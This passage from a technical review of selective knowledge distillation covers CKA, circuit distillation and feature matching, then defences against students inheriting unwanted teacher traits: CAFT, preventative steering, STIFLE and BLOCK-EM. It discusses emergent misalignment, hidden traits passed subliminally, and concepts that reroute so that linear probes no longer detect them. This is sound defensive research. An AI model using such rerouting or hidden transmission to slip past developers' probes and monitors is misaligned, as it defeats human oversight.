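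Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids this problem by comparing how each model relates its inputs to one another. For a batch of $m$ inputs, let $X$ hold the student's activations, with one row per input, and let $Y$ hold the teacher's. The matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ then contain the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. With $H=I-\frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, which subtracts the averages,

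$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

CKA is 1 when the two models have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Rotating or rescaling all of a model's activations does not change CKA. The table gives an invented example with three inputs.

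| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Input 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Input 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Squared distance from teacher | | 10 | 2 |
| CKA with teacher | | 1 | 0.75 |

Student A separates the inputs exactly as the teacher does, but along a different axis and at twice the scale. Student B's individual values are closer to the teacher's, but they don't distinguish input 2 from input 3.

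CKA does not correct for superposition. Two models can have the same features but pack them into their dimensions differently, which makes the models look less alike than they are. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) compares a network that has one feature per neuron with a network whose neurons each mix three features equally. Both networks have the same features, but a mixed neuron's correlation with its best match is only $1/\sqrt{3}\approx0.58$. The paper also describes pairs of small networks trained on the same 64 features from different random starting points. The networks in each pair arranged the features so differently that almost every neuron's correlation with its best match was below 0.5.

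Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that linear CKA, the version above, has the same weakness. If two layers independently pack the same $n$ uncorrelated features into $m$ dimensions at random, their CKA is about $m/(m+n)$. With the 28,665 features that Sarkar and Deka counted in 1,024 dimensions, that would be only 0.03. Related models score much higher. Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured an average CKA of 0.92 between GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, which started its training as a copy of every other GPT-2 layer. But in simulations by Liu and colleagues, two systems that shared only some features could score higher than two that had identical features but compressed them more heavily. Comparing sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations recovered much of the similarity that compression had hidden.

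A loss that maximises CKA therefore trains a student to copy both the teacher's features and the way the teacher packs them, which a narrow student may be unable to do. A student's heads can also be similar to the teacher's without having the same effect on the output. Faumi and Sumanathilaka looked for heads in DistilGPT-2 that resembled the ones GPT-2 uses to pick the right name in sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Some had attention patterns that correlated with those of the originals at up to 0.78, but none reproduced the originals' preference for the right name.

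### Circuit distillation

*Circuit Distillation* applies CKA to a small set of attention heads that perform one known task. The teacher was Llama 3 8B, and the students were the 1B and 3B models from the same family. In the entity-tracking task, a model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and completes a sentence such as "Box C contains the". The theory-of-mind task asks what a character in a story believes, often about something that happened out of the character's sight. Before distilling entity tracking, the researchers fine-tuned the teacher on arithmetic, which earlier work had found to strengthen the circuit for that task. For theory of mind, they fine-tuned it on general instructions.

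They then located the teacher's circuit. For entity tracking, they used path patching. They ran the teacher on a normal description, replaced part of its computation with values from a scrambled one, and measured how far the probability of the right object fell. They started with the heads that directly affect the answer and worked backwards to the heads that feed into them. When they set all heads outside the circuit to their average activations, the circuit scored 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the whole teacher and 0.02 for the same number of randomly chosen heads. For theory of mind, they ablated heads one at a time and kept those that mattered most.

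Next they paired each student head with a teacher head by ablation impact. Let $P_S(h)$ be the student's accuracy without head $h$ and $P_T(h')$ the teacher's accuracy without head $h'$. The paper defines the impact of either ablation as the student's normal accuracy minus the accuracy that remains. The student's normal accuracy cancels when the two impacts are compared, so the distance between heads is

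$$d(h,h')=\lvert P_S(h)-P_T(h')\rvert,$$

and each student head gets the teacher head with the smallest distance.

This rule can produce odd pairs. Suppose the student normally scores 0.72 and drops to 0.66 without a certain head. The teacher normally scores 0.85, but drops to 0.80 without head X and to 0.67 without head Y. The rule pairs the student's head with Y, because 0.67 is only 0.01 away from 0.66. But removing Y lowers the teacher's score by 18 points, while removing X lowers it by 5, much closer to the student's drop of 6. The rule also compares only how much heads matter, so it could pair two equally important heads that do different jobs. The researchers call the mapping heuristic.

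The training loss combines the teacher's answers with the alignment of the paired heads:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\mathrm{CKA}).$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers, and $\lambda$ was 0.5. CKA compares the heads' outputs at the final token of each prompt. Training updated only the student's circuit heads, which were 11% to 15% of its attention heads.

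The table gives accuracy for the whole student. The teacher scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of mind.

| Weights trained | Training signal | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| All | Teacher's answers | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| All | Teacher's probabilities | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
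| Circuit heads | Teacher's answers | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Circuit heads | CKA on matched heads | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Circuit heads | Answers, CKA on random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Circuit heads | Answers, CKA on whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Circuit heads | Answers, CKA on matched heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Circuit distillation gave the best result in every column, although it trained far fewer weights than standard distillation. Aligning randomly paired heads harmed the students, pushing them below their untrained scores. The whole-layer control is a stricter test of the head mapping than random pairing, because aligning whole layers is itself a sensible method. Matched heads beat it by 2 to 5 points, but the difference for the 3B student on theory of mind could be due to chance. The significance tests account only for the sampling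 of test questions, not for variation between training runs.

The researchers also fine-tuned students directly on the arithmetic data that had strengthened the teacher. Without learning from the teacher, the 3B model scored 0.83 on entity tracking and the 1B model scored 0.77, so circuit distillation had no advantage over giving the student the teacher's extra training data. Circuit distillation would be more useful to a developer who has the teacher's weights but not its data.

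Better scores don't prove that the student acquired the teacher's mechanism, so the researchers examined the 1B entity-tracking student more closely. CKA between paired heads rose from 0.37 to 0.71 with feature matching, and to 0.41 with training on answers alone. Some increase was expected because CKA was the training target, but two measures that were not part of the loss also improved. In the three head pairs most involved in fetching the answer, the share of the student's attention on the correct object rose from 37% to 56%, compared with 44% after training on answers alone. The researchers also repeated the path patching to rank the heads by causal importance. The correlation between the student's ranking and the teacher's rose from 0.18 to 0.55, compared with 0.27 after training on answers alone. These results are good evidence that part of the mechanism transferred.

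The method has three preconditions:

- The developer has access to the teacher's weights.
- Someone has already found a circuit that plausibly contributes to the capability.
- The student already has a weak version of the capability, so that ablating its heads gives something to match.

The second condition excludes most behaviours a developer would care about, since few traits have a known circuit. The third excludes cases like DistilGPT-2, which seems to have lost the name-picking circuit entirely.

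In the later paper *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) studied how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records and found that eight of its 1,600 attention heads accounted for about 62% of its preference for a code's first letter. The paper's method, MISTILL, trains the student on the teacher's written reasoning and adds a loss at the tokens where the teacher makes its choices. At each of those tokens, instead of pairing heads one by one, MISTILL averages attention over the most important heads in each model, about 40 of them, and trains the student to attend to the same stretches of text as the teacher.

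To test the result, Saha Roy found the student's most important heads and transplanted their outputs into a run on another patient's record. In SmolLM3-3B, these heads restored 42% of the choice between similar codes before training, 48% to 53% after training on the teacher's reasoning alone, and 77% after MISTILL. The gain disappeared when the student was trained to match unselected teacher heads. The student did not become detectably better at assigning codes, and Saha Roy does not claim that it copied the teacher's algorithm. The benefit is that the student's decisions depend on a few heads that people can inspect. This held mainly for the choice between similar codes, although the loss covered other decisions too.

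### Matching only what affects the output

Circuit methods require identifying a circuit first. In *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?*, Saadi and Wang (2026) propose a less compute-intensive way to choose what to match. They argue that an activation matters only through its effect on the output, so a student should match the parts of the teacher's activation that the output depends on most. They call this pattern of dependence the teacher's functional geometry.

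Their method, Flex-KD, gives each number $h_i$ in the teacher's activation a score,

$$G_i=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left\lvert\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h_i}\right\rvert\right],$$

where $f$ summarises the teacher's output as a single number and the average is over the training data. If the student's activation has 768 numbers, Flex-KD selects the 768 teacher numbers with the highest scores and trains the student's activations to correlate with them. It needs no extra network to convert between widths.

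Saadi and Wang checked the scores by deleting parts of the teacher's activation on three language tasks. Deleting the lowest-scoring half had little or no effect, while deleting even a modest share of the highest-scoring numbers ruined performance. When they distilled a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters into one with 124 million to classify film reviews, the student reached 95.1% with Flex-KD, 94.7% with CKA, 94.2% with output probabilities alone and 94.0% with a learned conversion network. The ranking was the same for a much smaller BERT student, but all the differences were around a point or less.

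The score measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each number, but not how much that number varies. For example, suppose the output is $3h_1+0.1h_2$, where $h_1$ stays within 0.1 of zero and $h_2$ ranges between −10 and 10. Flex-KD ranks $h_1$ first, although $h_2$ can move the output by up to 1 and $h_1$ by at most 0.3.

Like Sarkar and Deka's importance ranking, the score gives little weight to rare behaviours because it averages over the data. If a number has a gradient of 10 on one input in a thousand and no effect on the rest, its score is 0.01. A number with a constant gradient of 0.1 scores ten times higher. A developer can influence the selection by choosing the data, but the score does not distinguish wanted effects from unwanted ones.

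### When a closer match does not help

Experiments on image classifiers give reason for caution about matching features for its own sake. In *A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs*, Balachandran and Prashant (2026) trained students of several widths, and one with a different design, MobileNetV2, to sort small images into 100 classes. They compared each feature-matching run with a logit-distillation run that used the same teacher, settings and random seed.

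Adding a FitNets-style loss lowered accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the main family of students and 0.4 in MobileNetV2. Attention transfer, which trains the student to match the teacher's map of where it responds in an image, lowered accuracy by 0.25 points in the main family but raised it by 0.62 in MobileNetV2. The widest student trained this way matched the teacher's map more closely than its logit-distilled counterpart on each of 2,025 images, but was still 0.24 points less accurate on average.

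Part of the difficulty is choosing the weight of the extra loss. With the same weight, the gradient of the attention loss at the start of training was about 12 times as large as that of the distillation loss in the narrowest student, but only 5 times as large in MobileNetV2. Raising the weight tenfold in the narrowest student lowered its score by nearly 7 points. These methods matched whole layers, so their failures aren't direct evidence against choosing features by their function, but any method with an added loss has the same tuning problem.

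*Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (Abbasi, 2026) describes a case where matching representations seemed ideal. The models identify which web service encrypted traffic comes from, and ideally they also flag traffic from services they have never seen. A detector using the teacher's last internal layer scored 0.073 higher at spotting unfamiliar traffic than one using a small model's, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard detector using only the logits performed the same with either model, so the teacher's advantage appeared to be in its representation.

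Abbasi distilled one of the teacher's component networks in two ways. Compared with a student trained without a teacher, the student that matched the network's logits improved by 0.078, while the one that matched its representation improved by only 0.014, which could be chance. The representation loss, like CKA, compared patterns of similarity between inputs, but the detector measured distances to the average activation for each known service. Matching the representation probably helped less because two models can have the same pattern of similarities but different distances. Ignoring such differences makes it possible to compare different models, but it also leaves part of the student's representation unconstrained.

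Abbasi did not tune the weight of the representation loss and tested it in just one of three training periods, so the result is only suggestive. The successful student's performance may not come from what it inherited from the teacher. Training without a teacher, on the correct labels with a little probability spread over the other classes, gave slightly better detection than distilling logits from the full teacher.

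### Inheriting the right features from biased data

In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested whether a student can learn from its teacher to ignore a misleading feature in the training data. In their training photographs, waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier could label the birds correctly from the background alone. The teacher had already learned, with separate guidance, to rely on the bird.

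They matched explanations instead of activations. An explanation here is a heat map of the parts of an image that count towards the predicted class, and the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{KD}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(E_T,E_S)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{KD}}$ is the logit distillation loss, and $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's heat maps for the class the teacher predicts. Heat maps refer to places in the image, so they can be compared across models with different internals.

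The test photographs reversed the backgrounds. The table gives the results for the longest training, with a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student.

| Loss | Accuracy, usual backgrounds | Accuracy, reversed backgrounds | Agreement with teacher, reversed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 97.3% | 37.9% | 69.2% |
| Logits and explanations | 98.8% | 47.7% | 80.2% |

The two students scored almost equally well on the usual backgrounds, but the student trained without explanations relied much more on the background. Even the better student got more than half the reversed images wrong on a task with only two classes, so matching explanations reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The teacher's own accuracy limited what was possible, because it could have been right on at most 69% of these images, given how often it agreed with the first student. Two older methods that match internal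 activations or attention maps reached 49.3% and 47.5%, so the benefit isn't unique to explanations.

### Whether unchosen behaviours stay behind

These experiments show that a developer can strengthen a chosen mechanism in a student, at least for a narrow task. They are much weaker evidence that the student doesn't inherit the teacher's other behaviours. *Circuit Distillation* tested its students only on the task they were learning. In the bird experiment, the unwanted feature came from the training images rather than the teacher, which was used to correct it. None of the feature-matching experiments above gave a teacher an unrelated trait and then checked whether the student acquired it.

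There is also a simple reason to expect such traits to pass. Most of these methods keep the ordinary loss on the teacher's outputs and add a second term, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{output}}+\lambda\nabla L_{\text{feature}}.$$

The second term pushes the student towards the chosen features, but the first can still transfer whatever the teacher's text or probabilities carry. Training only a few heads, as in circuit distillation, might restrict what the student inherits, but small updates don't guarantee this. Feng and colleagues found that a preference for cats transferred best through the smallest LoRA updates they tried.

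A developer could drop the output term and train the student on the chosen features alone. In circuit distillation, training on CKA alone barely improved entity tracking and made theory of mind worse. A more promising option is to add correct answers from another source, so that the chosen features are the only signal from the teacher. Abbasi's representation-matching student was trained in roughly this way. It avoided a weakness in unknown-traffic detection that the logit-distilled students inherited, but it also gained little of the teacher's strength. Unwanted features could still transfer with this method, because CKA compares a head's entire output, including any unwanted features in superposition with the wanted ones.

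Distillation makes students drop some features regardless of which ones the developer wants to keep, as in Sarkar and Deka's account of narrow students. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) compared image classifiers and found that distilled students used about 60 features per image, almost the same as the teacher's 59, while similar models trained without a teacher used about 71. The distilled students suppressed features that were rare and less informative.

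Research on choosing features to exclude is sparse. *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation* (2026) sets out five choices in designing a selective method, including which representations to align, but does not explore that one. The closest method is Concept Distillation, which Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), it makes a student more or less sensitive to concepts defined in the teacher. Developers can therefore use it to target an unwanted concept, but only one they have already identified.

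A direct test would start with two teachers that have the same wanted skill, only one of which also has an unrelated trait, such as accepting harm. The researcher would train students of each teacher on its outputs alone, on its outputs plus the chosen features, and on correct answers from another source plus the chosen features. If students trained the third way learned the skill and accepted harm equally regardless of their teacher, this would show that matching chosen features can pass on a skill without passing on the unrelated trait.

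## Blocking unwanted directions in the student

Feature matching strengthens wanted behaviours, but the student can still learn unwanted ones from the teacher's outputs. A developer who has a direction for an unwanted behaviour can block that direction in the student during training, or remove it from the finished weights, without changing the training data.

Researchers have tried most of these methods only on ordinary fine-tuning, with data that openly shows the unwanted behaviour. The two exceptions are the method in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, described earlier, which resets a student's vector, and STIFLE, which removes a direction from the student's weights without knowing the trait in advance.

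### Concept ablation fine-tuning

*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAFT, a method that removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations while it trains. A researcher first finds candidate directions using either sparse autoencoder features or principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the directions along which activations vary most. The researcher then reads the texts that activate each candidate and selects for removal the directions that represent an unwanted concept. The search uses only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to ordinary chat prompts, so it needs no examples of the misbehaviour.

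Let $d_1,\dots,d_k$ be the chosen directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. During training, CAFT replaces each activation $h$ with

$$h'=h-\sum_{i=1}^{k}(h\cdot d_i)\,d_i.$$

The projection also removes the same components from the gradient during backpropagation. Later layers therefore can't use the directions to fit the data, and earlier layers aren't trained to strengthen them. After training, the developer turns off the projection and the model runs normally.

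The main test was emergent misalignment in two models fine-tuned on insecure code. Some of the directions chosen for ablation responded to text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. CAFT made misaligned answers about ten times rarer overall, without making the models worse at the training task. With PCA directions, the reduction was 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6-fold in Mistral-Small-24B. Models trained on fewer examples were much more misaligned than CAFT models that were equally likely to write insecure code, so the reduction was not simply due to learning less. Ablating directions selected by a researcher worked better than ablating random or top-ranked ones.

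Two further tasks are closer to selective distillation, because a wanted and an unwanted pattern occurred together in every training example. In one, the model had to choose a pronoun by grammar, although the gender associated with a profession predicted the answer equally well. In the other, the model saw two questions at once and had to learn which one to answer. The test questions reversed the misleading cue. CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and here autoencoder features worked better than PCA. It failed when the two questions were about subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers could not isolate features for concepts so closely related.

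CAFT ablates both the unwanted directions and the gradient along them, and the team later tested the two effects separately. Ablating the directions while leaving the gradient intact worked almost as well as CAFT in one model and not at all in the other. In the second model, ablating only the gradient recovered most of the benefit. The team does not know why the models differ.

### Preventative steering

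Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) takes a nearly opposite approach. A persona vector is the difference between a model's mean activations when it shows a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and when it doesn't. Anthropic first subtracted the vector from the activations of models that had already acquired the trait. This reversed the change in personality but made the models less intelligent. Preventative steering, which Anthropic compares to a vaccine, instead adds the vector during training, pushing the model towards the unwanted trait, and removes it afterwards.

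An invented example shows why it can work. Let $r$ be the reading along a trait's vector, and suppose the model predicts the training answers best when $r=5$, with a loss of $\tfrac12(r-5)^2$. The model's own reading starts at 1, and steering adds a fixed amount to it.

| Steering added | Reading with steering | Loss at the start | Push on the model's own reading | Own reading after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
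| 0 | 1 | 8 | +4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Without steering, the model acquires the trait. At a steering strength of 4, steering supplies all of the trait that the data contain, so the model learns none of it. At a strength of 6, steering supplies too much, and training compensates by pushing the model's own reading for the trait below its starting point.

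### What steering does to the gradient

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured this push in real models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA on intensely malicious answers and had another model score the results for evil, from 0 to 100. The score was 91.7 without a defence, 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting.

They also measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. A positive value means that training strengthens the trait. Before training, the cosine was 0.0122 without a defence, 0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. Consistent with these values, the average reading along the evil vector, relative to the original model, rose by 5.7 without a defence and by 2.2 with inoculation, but fell by 7.0 with steering.

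Because steering can reverse the push, it can also weaken a trait the model already has. When Grant and colleagues continued training an already malicious model on malicious data, steering lowered its final score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation with a bank of three prompts lowered it by 0.7. Steering could therefore be useful when a student has the unwanted trait from earlier training.

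The protection also reduced other learning. Grant and colleagues had chosen a steering strength of 2 using a version of the data written entirely in capitals. A selective defence would block the malice and let the model learn the capitals, but steering at that strength cut the share of capitals from 99.4% to 50.8%. Stronger steering brought the evil score as low as 2.8, but it also stopped the model from learning the capitals. In distillation, a developer would similarly have to check how much of the teacher's desired behaviour the student still learns.

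To test whether the gradient matters, the researchers altered its component along the evil vector at every layer, without steering. When they forced the component to weaken the trait, the evil score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Forcing it to strengthen the trait made a model trained on harmless data score 97.7. But removing the component only reduced the score from 90.0 to 89.6, so a developer can't rely on removing the gradient along a single direction. CAFT may do better because it usually blocks several directions and keeps them from reaching later layers.

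The change in gradient explains only part of the protection. Removing the gradient's component along the vector during steering weakened the protection, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, but did not eliminate it. Much as in the example above, the loss was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, close to where the push changed sign. Protection kept improving at higher strengths.

Steering shifted the gradient towards weakening the trait for all six traits in the main comparison and for malice in three other models, but this did not guarantee protection. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering lowered hallucination only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Llama-3.1-8B, the evil score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with inoculation. In Qwen3-4B, hallucination stayed at 98.5. The gradient in that model had pointed away from the trait even before steering, which was an early sign that the method might fail. Measuring the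 gradient before training is therefore an imperfect check on a vector, but it takes little compute.

### Comparing the methods

*Inoculation Adapters* compares CAFT, preventative steering and inoculation prompting in nine fine-tuning experiments. On average, CAFT was worse than the other two at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. In the paper's own method, the developer trains an adapter on the unwanted trait, freezes it, and leaves it attached while training a second adapter on the task, then discards the first. This follows the same logic as preventative steering, but an adapter can represent behaviour that a fixed vector can't.

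In one experiment, the training answers were in French and encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The researchers wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't use the cipher on request. With the adapters, models learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no unencoded French words. Across the nine experiments, the adapters gave the best trade-offs, but the confidence intervals were wide.

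None of these comparisons used a teacher whose traits were invisible in its data. The steering-vector account of subliminal learning suggests that preventative steering should work with such a teacher too, because a student that already has the teacher's vector during training is under less pressure to learn one of its own. The developer would still have to know the trait to compute the vector.

### Side effects on safety

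Steering towards one trait can affect others. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, examined side effects on harmless training data and recommend the method because it preserves general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that showed either hallucination or sycophancy, at steering strengths from 0 to 3. The table includes the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test, that each model complied with.

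| Trait in the data | Model | Trait score, strength 3 | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
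| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%. The hallucination vector therefore changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. Most of the change in refusals had already happened at a steering strength of 1.25, when every model still scored above 96% for hallucination. The change was welcome here, probably because the hallucination data had reduced refusals and steering counteracted this.

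Steering against sycophancy had smaller effects, which differed between safety tests. The larger Qwen model's HarmBench result did not change, but its compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the changes in safety. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences are unreliable.

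### STIFLE: finding the direction without knowing the trait

CAFT and preventative steering require a developer to recognise or name the unwanted concept. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee et al., 2026) addresses subliminal learning when the trait is unknown. Its method, STIFLE, relies on the teacher passing on a trait through everything it writes, while the skills involved vary from task to task. For example, a teacher that prefers owls passes on that preference through both number sequences and news summaries.

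The developer has one teacher generate $m$ datasets for different tasks, then fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. Let $\Delta_j$ be the change in the weights after training on dataset $j$. STIFLE computes the mean update, the variation around it, and an estimate $\hat u$ of the trait's direction:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac1m\sum_{j}\Delta_j,\qquad S=\frac1m\sum_{j}(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top,\qquad \hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

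Averaging cancels whatever is specific to one task, but the mean may still consist mostly of shared skills. Multiplying the mean by $S^{-1}$ divides it by the variance, which shrinks it along directions where the datasets differ. The experiments involved about 20 million adapter weights, so $S$ is far too large to invert directly. Since $S$ is computed from only $m$ updates, an equivalent calculation inverts an $m\times m$ matrix instead.

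The method rests on three assumptions:

1. The trait appears in every update with the same sign, and its strength varies much less, relative to its mean, than that of any shared capability.
2. The tasks do not need the trait, so its strength across datasets is uncorrelated with the strength of any capability.
3. The datasets are varied enough for their task-specific parts to cancel in the average.

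The inconsistency $\rho$ of a direction is the variance of the updates along it divided by the square of their mean. Egan and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold and the capability part of the mean update is at least as large as the trait part, the share of $\hat u$'s squared length that lies off the trait is at most $(\rho_{\text{trait}}/\rho_{\text{capability}})^2$ plus a small error.

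The table uses an invented model with two weights, one for the trait and one for a capability. Each pair lists the trait's strength first.

| | Tasks do not need the trait | Tasks need the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Update from dataset 1 | (0.8, 1) | (0.3, 1) |
| Update from dataset 2 | (1.2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Update from dataset 3 | (0.8, 5) | (1.5, 5) |
| Update from dataset 4 | (1.2, 5) | (1.7, 5) |
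| Mean update | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Mean update multiplied by $S^{-1}$ | (25, 0.75) | (10, −2.25) |
| Mean update after removing $\hat u$ | (−0.09, 2.97) | (0.69, 3.07) |

When the tasks do not need the trait, its variance is 0.04 and the capability's is 4. Dividing the means by these variances gives 25 for the trait and 0.75 for the capability. This raises the trait's share of the squared length from 10% in the mean update to 99.9% in the estimate $\hat u$. Removing the component along $\hat u$ eliminates nearly all of the trait and changes the capability very little.

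When the tasks need the trait, the datasets that use the capability more also contain more of the trait. The estimated direction then mixes the trait with a negative amount of the capability, and blocking that direction removes only 31% of the trait. With other numbers, the same mixing could damage the capability instead. Even a perfect estimate would not protect a skill that depends on the trait.

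Egan and colleagues did not test this case. They think it is unlikely for preferences, personas or sycophancy, and point out that a link between trait and skill in one dataset does little harm if the others lack it. That argument is weaker for a trait such as caution, which could affect how a model approaches many kinds of tasks.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, rank-8 LoRA and teachers each told to love one of nine animals. The ten tasks included continuing number sequences, writing code, solving maths problems, summarising news, and extending lists of names or minerals. A filter removed references to the animal, including names such as Lionel and Leo from the lion-loving teacher's lists. All ten tasks could transmit a preference, but not every task transmitted every preference. News summaries transmitted a preference for whales almost completely, but not one for giraffes.

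For each task, the researchers estimated the direction from the other nine and edited the remaining student's update:

$$\Delta'=\Delta-\alpha(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

At some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the edit removed the preference while preserving task performance. The direction found on nine tasks therefore generalised to a tenth. However, the researchers scored the list tasks only on whether the answers had the right format, and they did not score the code. The teacher was also the student's base model with an added instruction, so the experiments don't show whether STIFLE preserves skills learned from a stronger teacher.

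Larger values of $\alpha$ help identify the trait. Between about 5 and 8, the edited model began to mention the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. At higher values, its output became incoherent. A developer can therefore raise $\alpha$ to see what the direction represents, write a test for that trait, and then choose the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the trait undetectable.

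This inspection is necessary because STIFLE always returns a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. If a teacher consistently passes on both flattery and caution, the estimated direction would probably blend them, and removing it would weaken both. STIFLE can show a developer that something is passing to every student, but it doesn't separate wanted traits from unwanted ones. Egan and colleagues also haven't tested it on backdoors or other traits that appear only under some conditions.

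### When a blocked behaviour takes another route

Blocking a direction does not remove the reason for learning the behaviour. If the behaviour still helps the student predict its training data, the optimiser may find another way to represent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, observed this in emergent misalignment. They found 20 sparse autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B that could both cause and repair the misalignment, and penalised the model for moving them in the harmful direction. For a feature $k$ that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

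$$\max\big(0,\;z_k-z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is its activation during training and $z_k^{\text{original}}$ its activation in the original model on the same text. The penalty is zero unless training strengthens the feature.

After one pass through the data, this reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of harmful training data, with little effect on the narrow task. It also gave a better trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting. Over further passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty.

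Misalignment still returned when all the layers after the blocked one were frozen. Replacing the blocked layer's activations with the original model's made the misalignment disappear, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer, apparently along features outside the blocked set. A new search of that layer found more features that could produce misalignment, and blocking both sets kept misalignment lower during longer training.

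*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same tendency deliberately. It ablates every known refusal direction during training on harmful prompts, so that the model has to develop a new and independent one. An attacker who disables one direction would then leave others working. The same redundancy is a problem for a developer who is trying to remove a trait.

STIFLE edits the student after training, so the optimiser cannot adapt to the edit during distillation, but later training may still restore the behaviour. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering into models' weights and then fine-tuned them further. In some runs the original behaviour came back even though the edit was still in place, so an intact edit does not prove that the behaviour is still absent. The study did not test whether the recovered behaviour used a different direction.

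A rerouted behaviour is also harder to detect, because the probe that guided the blocking may no longer find it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes how a concept can move to a new direction or persist in a nonlinear form that no linear probe detects. In most of the paper's experiments, a newly trained linear probe could still find the concept. A developer should therefore train new probes on the student instead of reusing those that guided its training.

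They also propose penalising a model's reliance on a concept, measured by how much its output changes when the concept's activation changes. The concept can then remain in the model as long as it doesn't affect the relevant decision. This suits traits that the student must recognise but should not act on, and it reduces the pressure to hide the concept elsewhere.

Rerouting could be more likely in distillation than in these experiments, because training runs are often long and the teacher's outputs carry the trait throughout. A short pilot run could therefore make a block look more effective than it is, so the developer needs to keep measuring the behaviour during the full run and search for new directions if it starts to return.

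## Keeping refusals and other safety behaviour through distillation

A student can also lose behaviour that nobody tried to remove. The best-documented case is refusal of harmful requests. Many students start as chat models that already refuse these requests, and training them on harmless requests can weaken their refusals.

### Harmless data and the chat template

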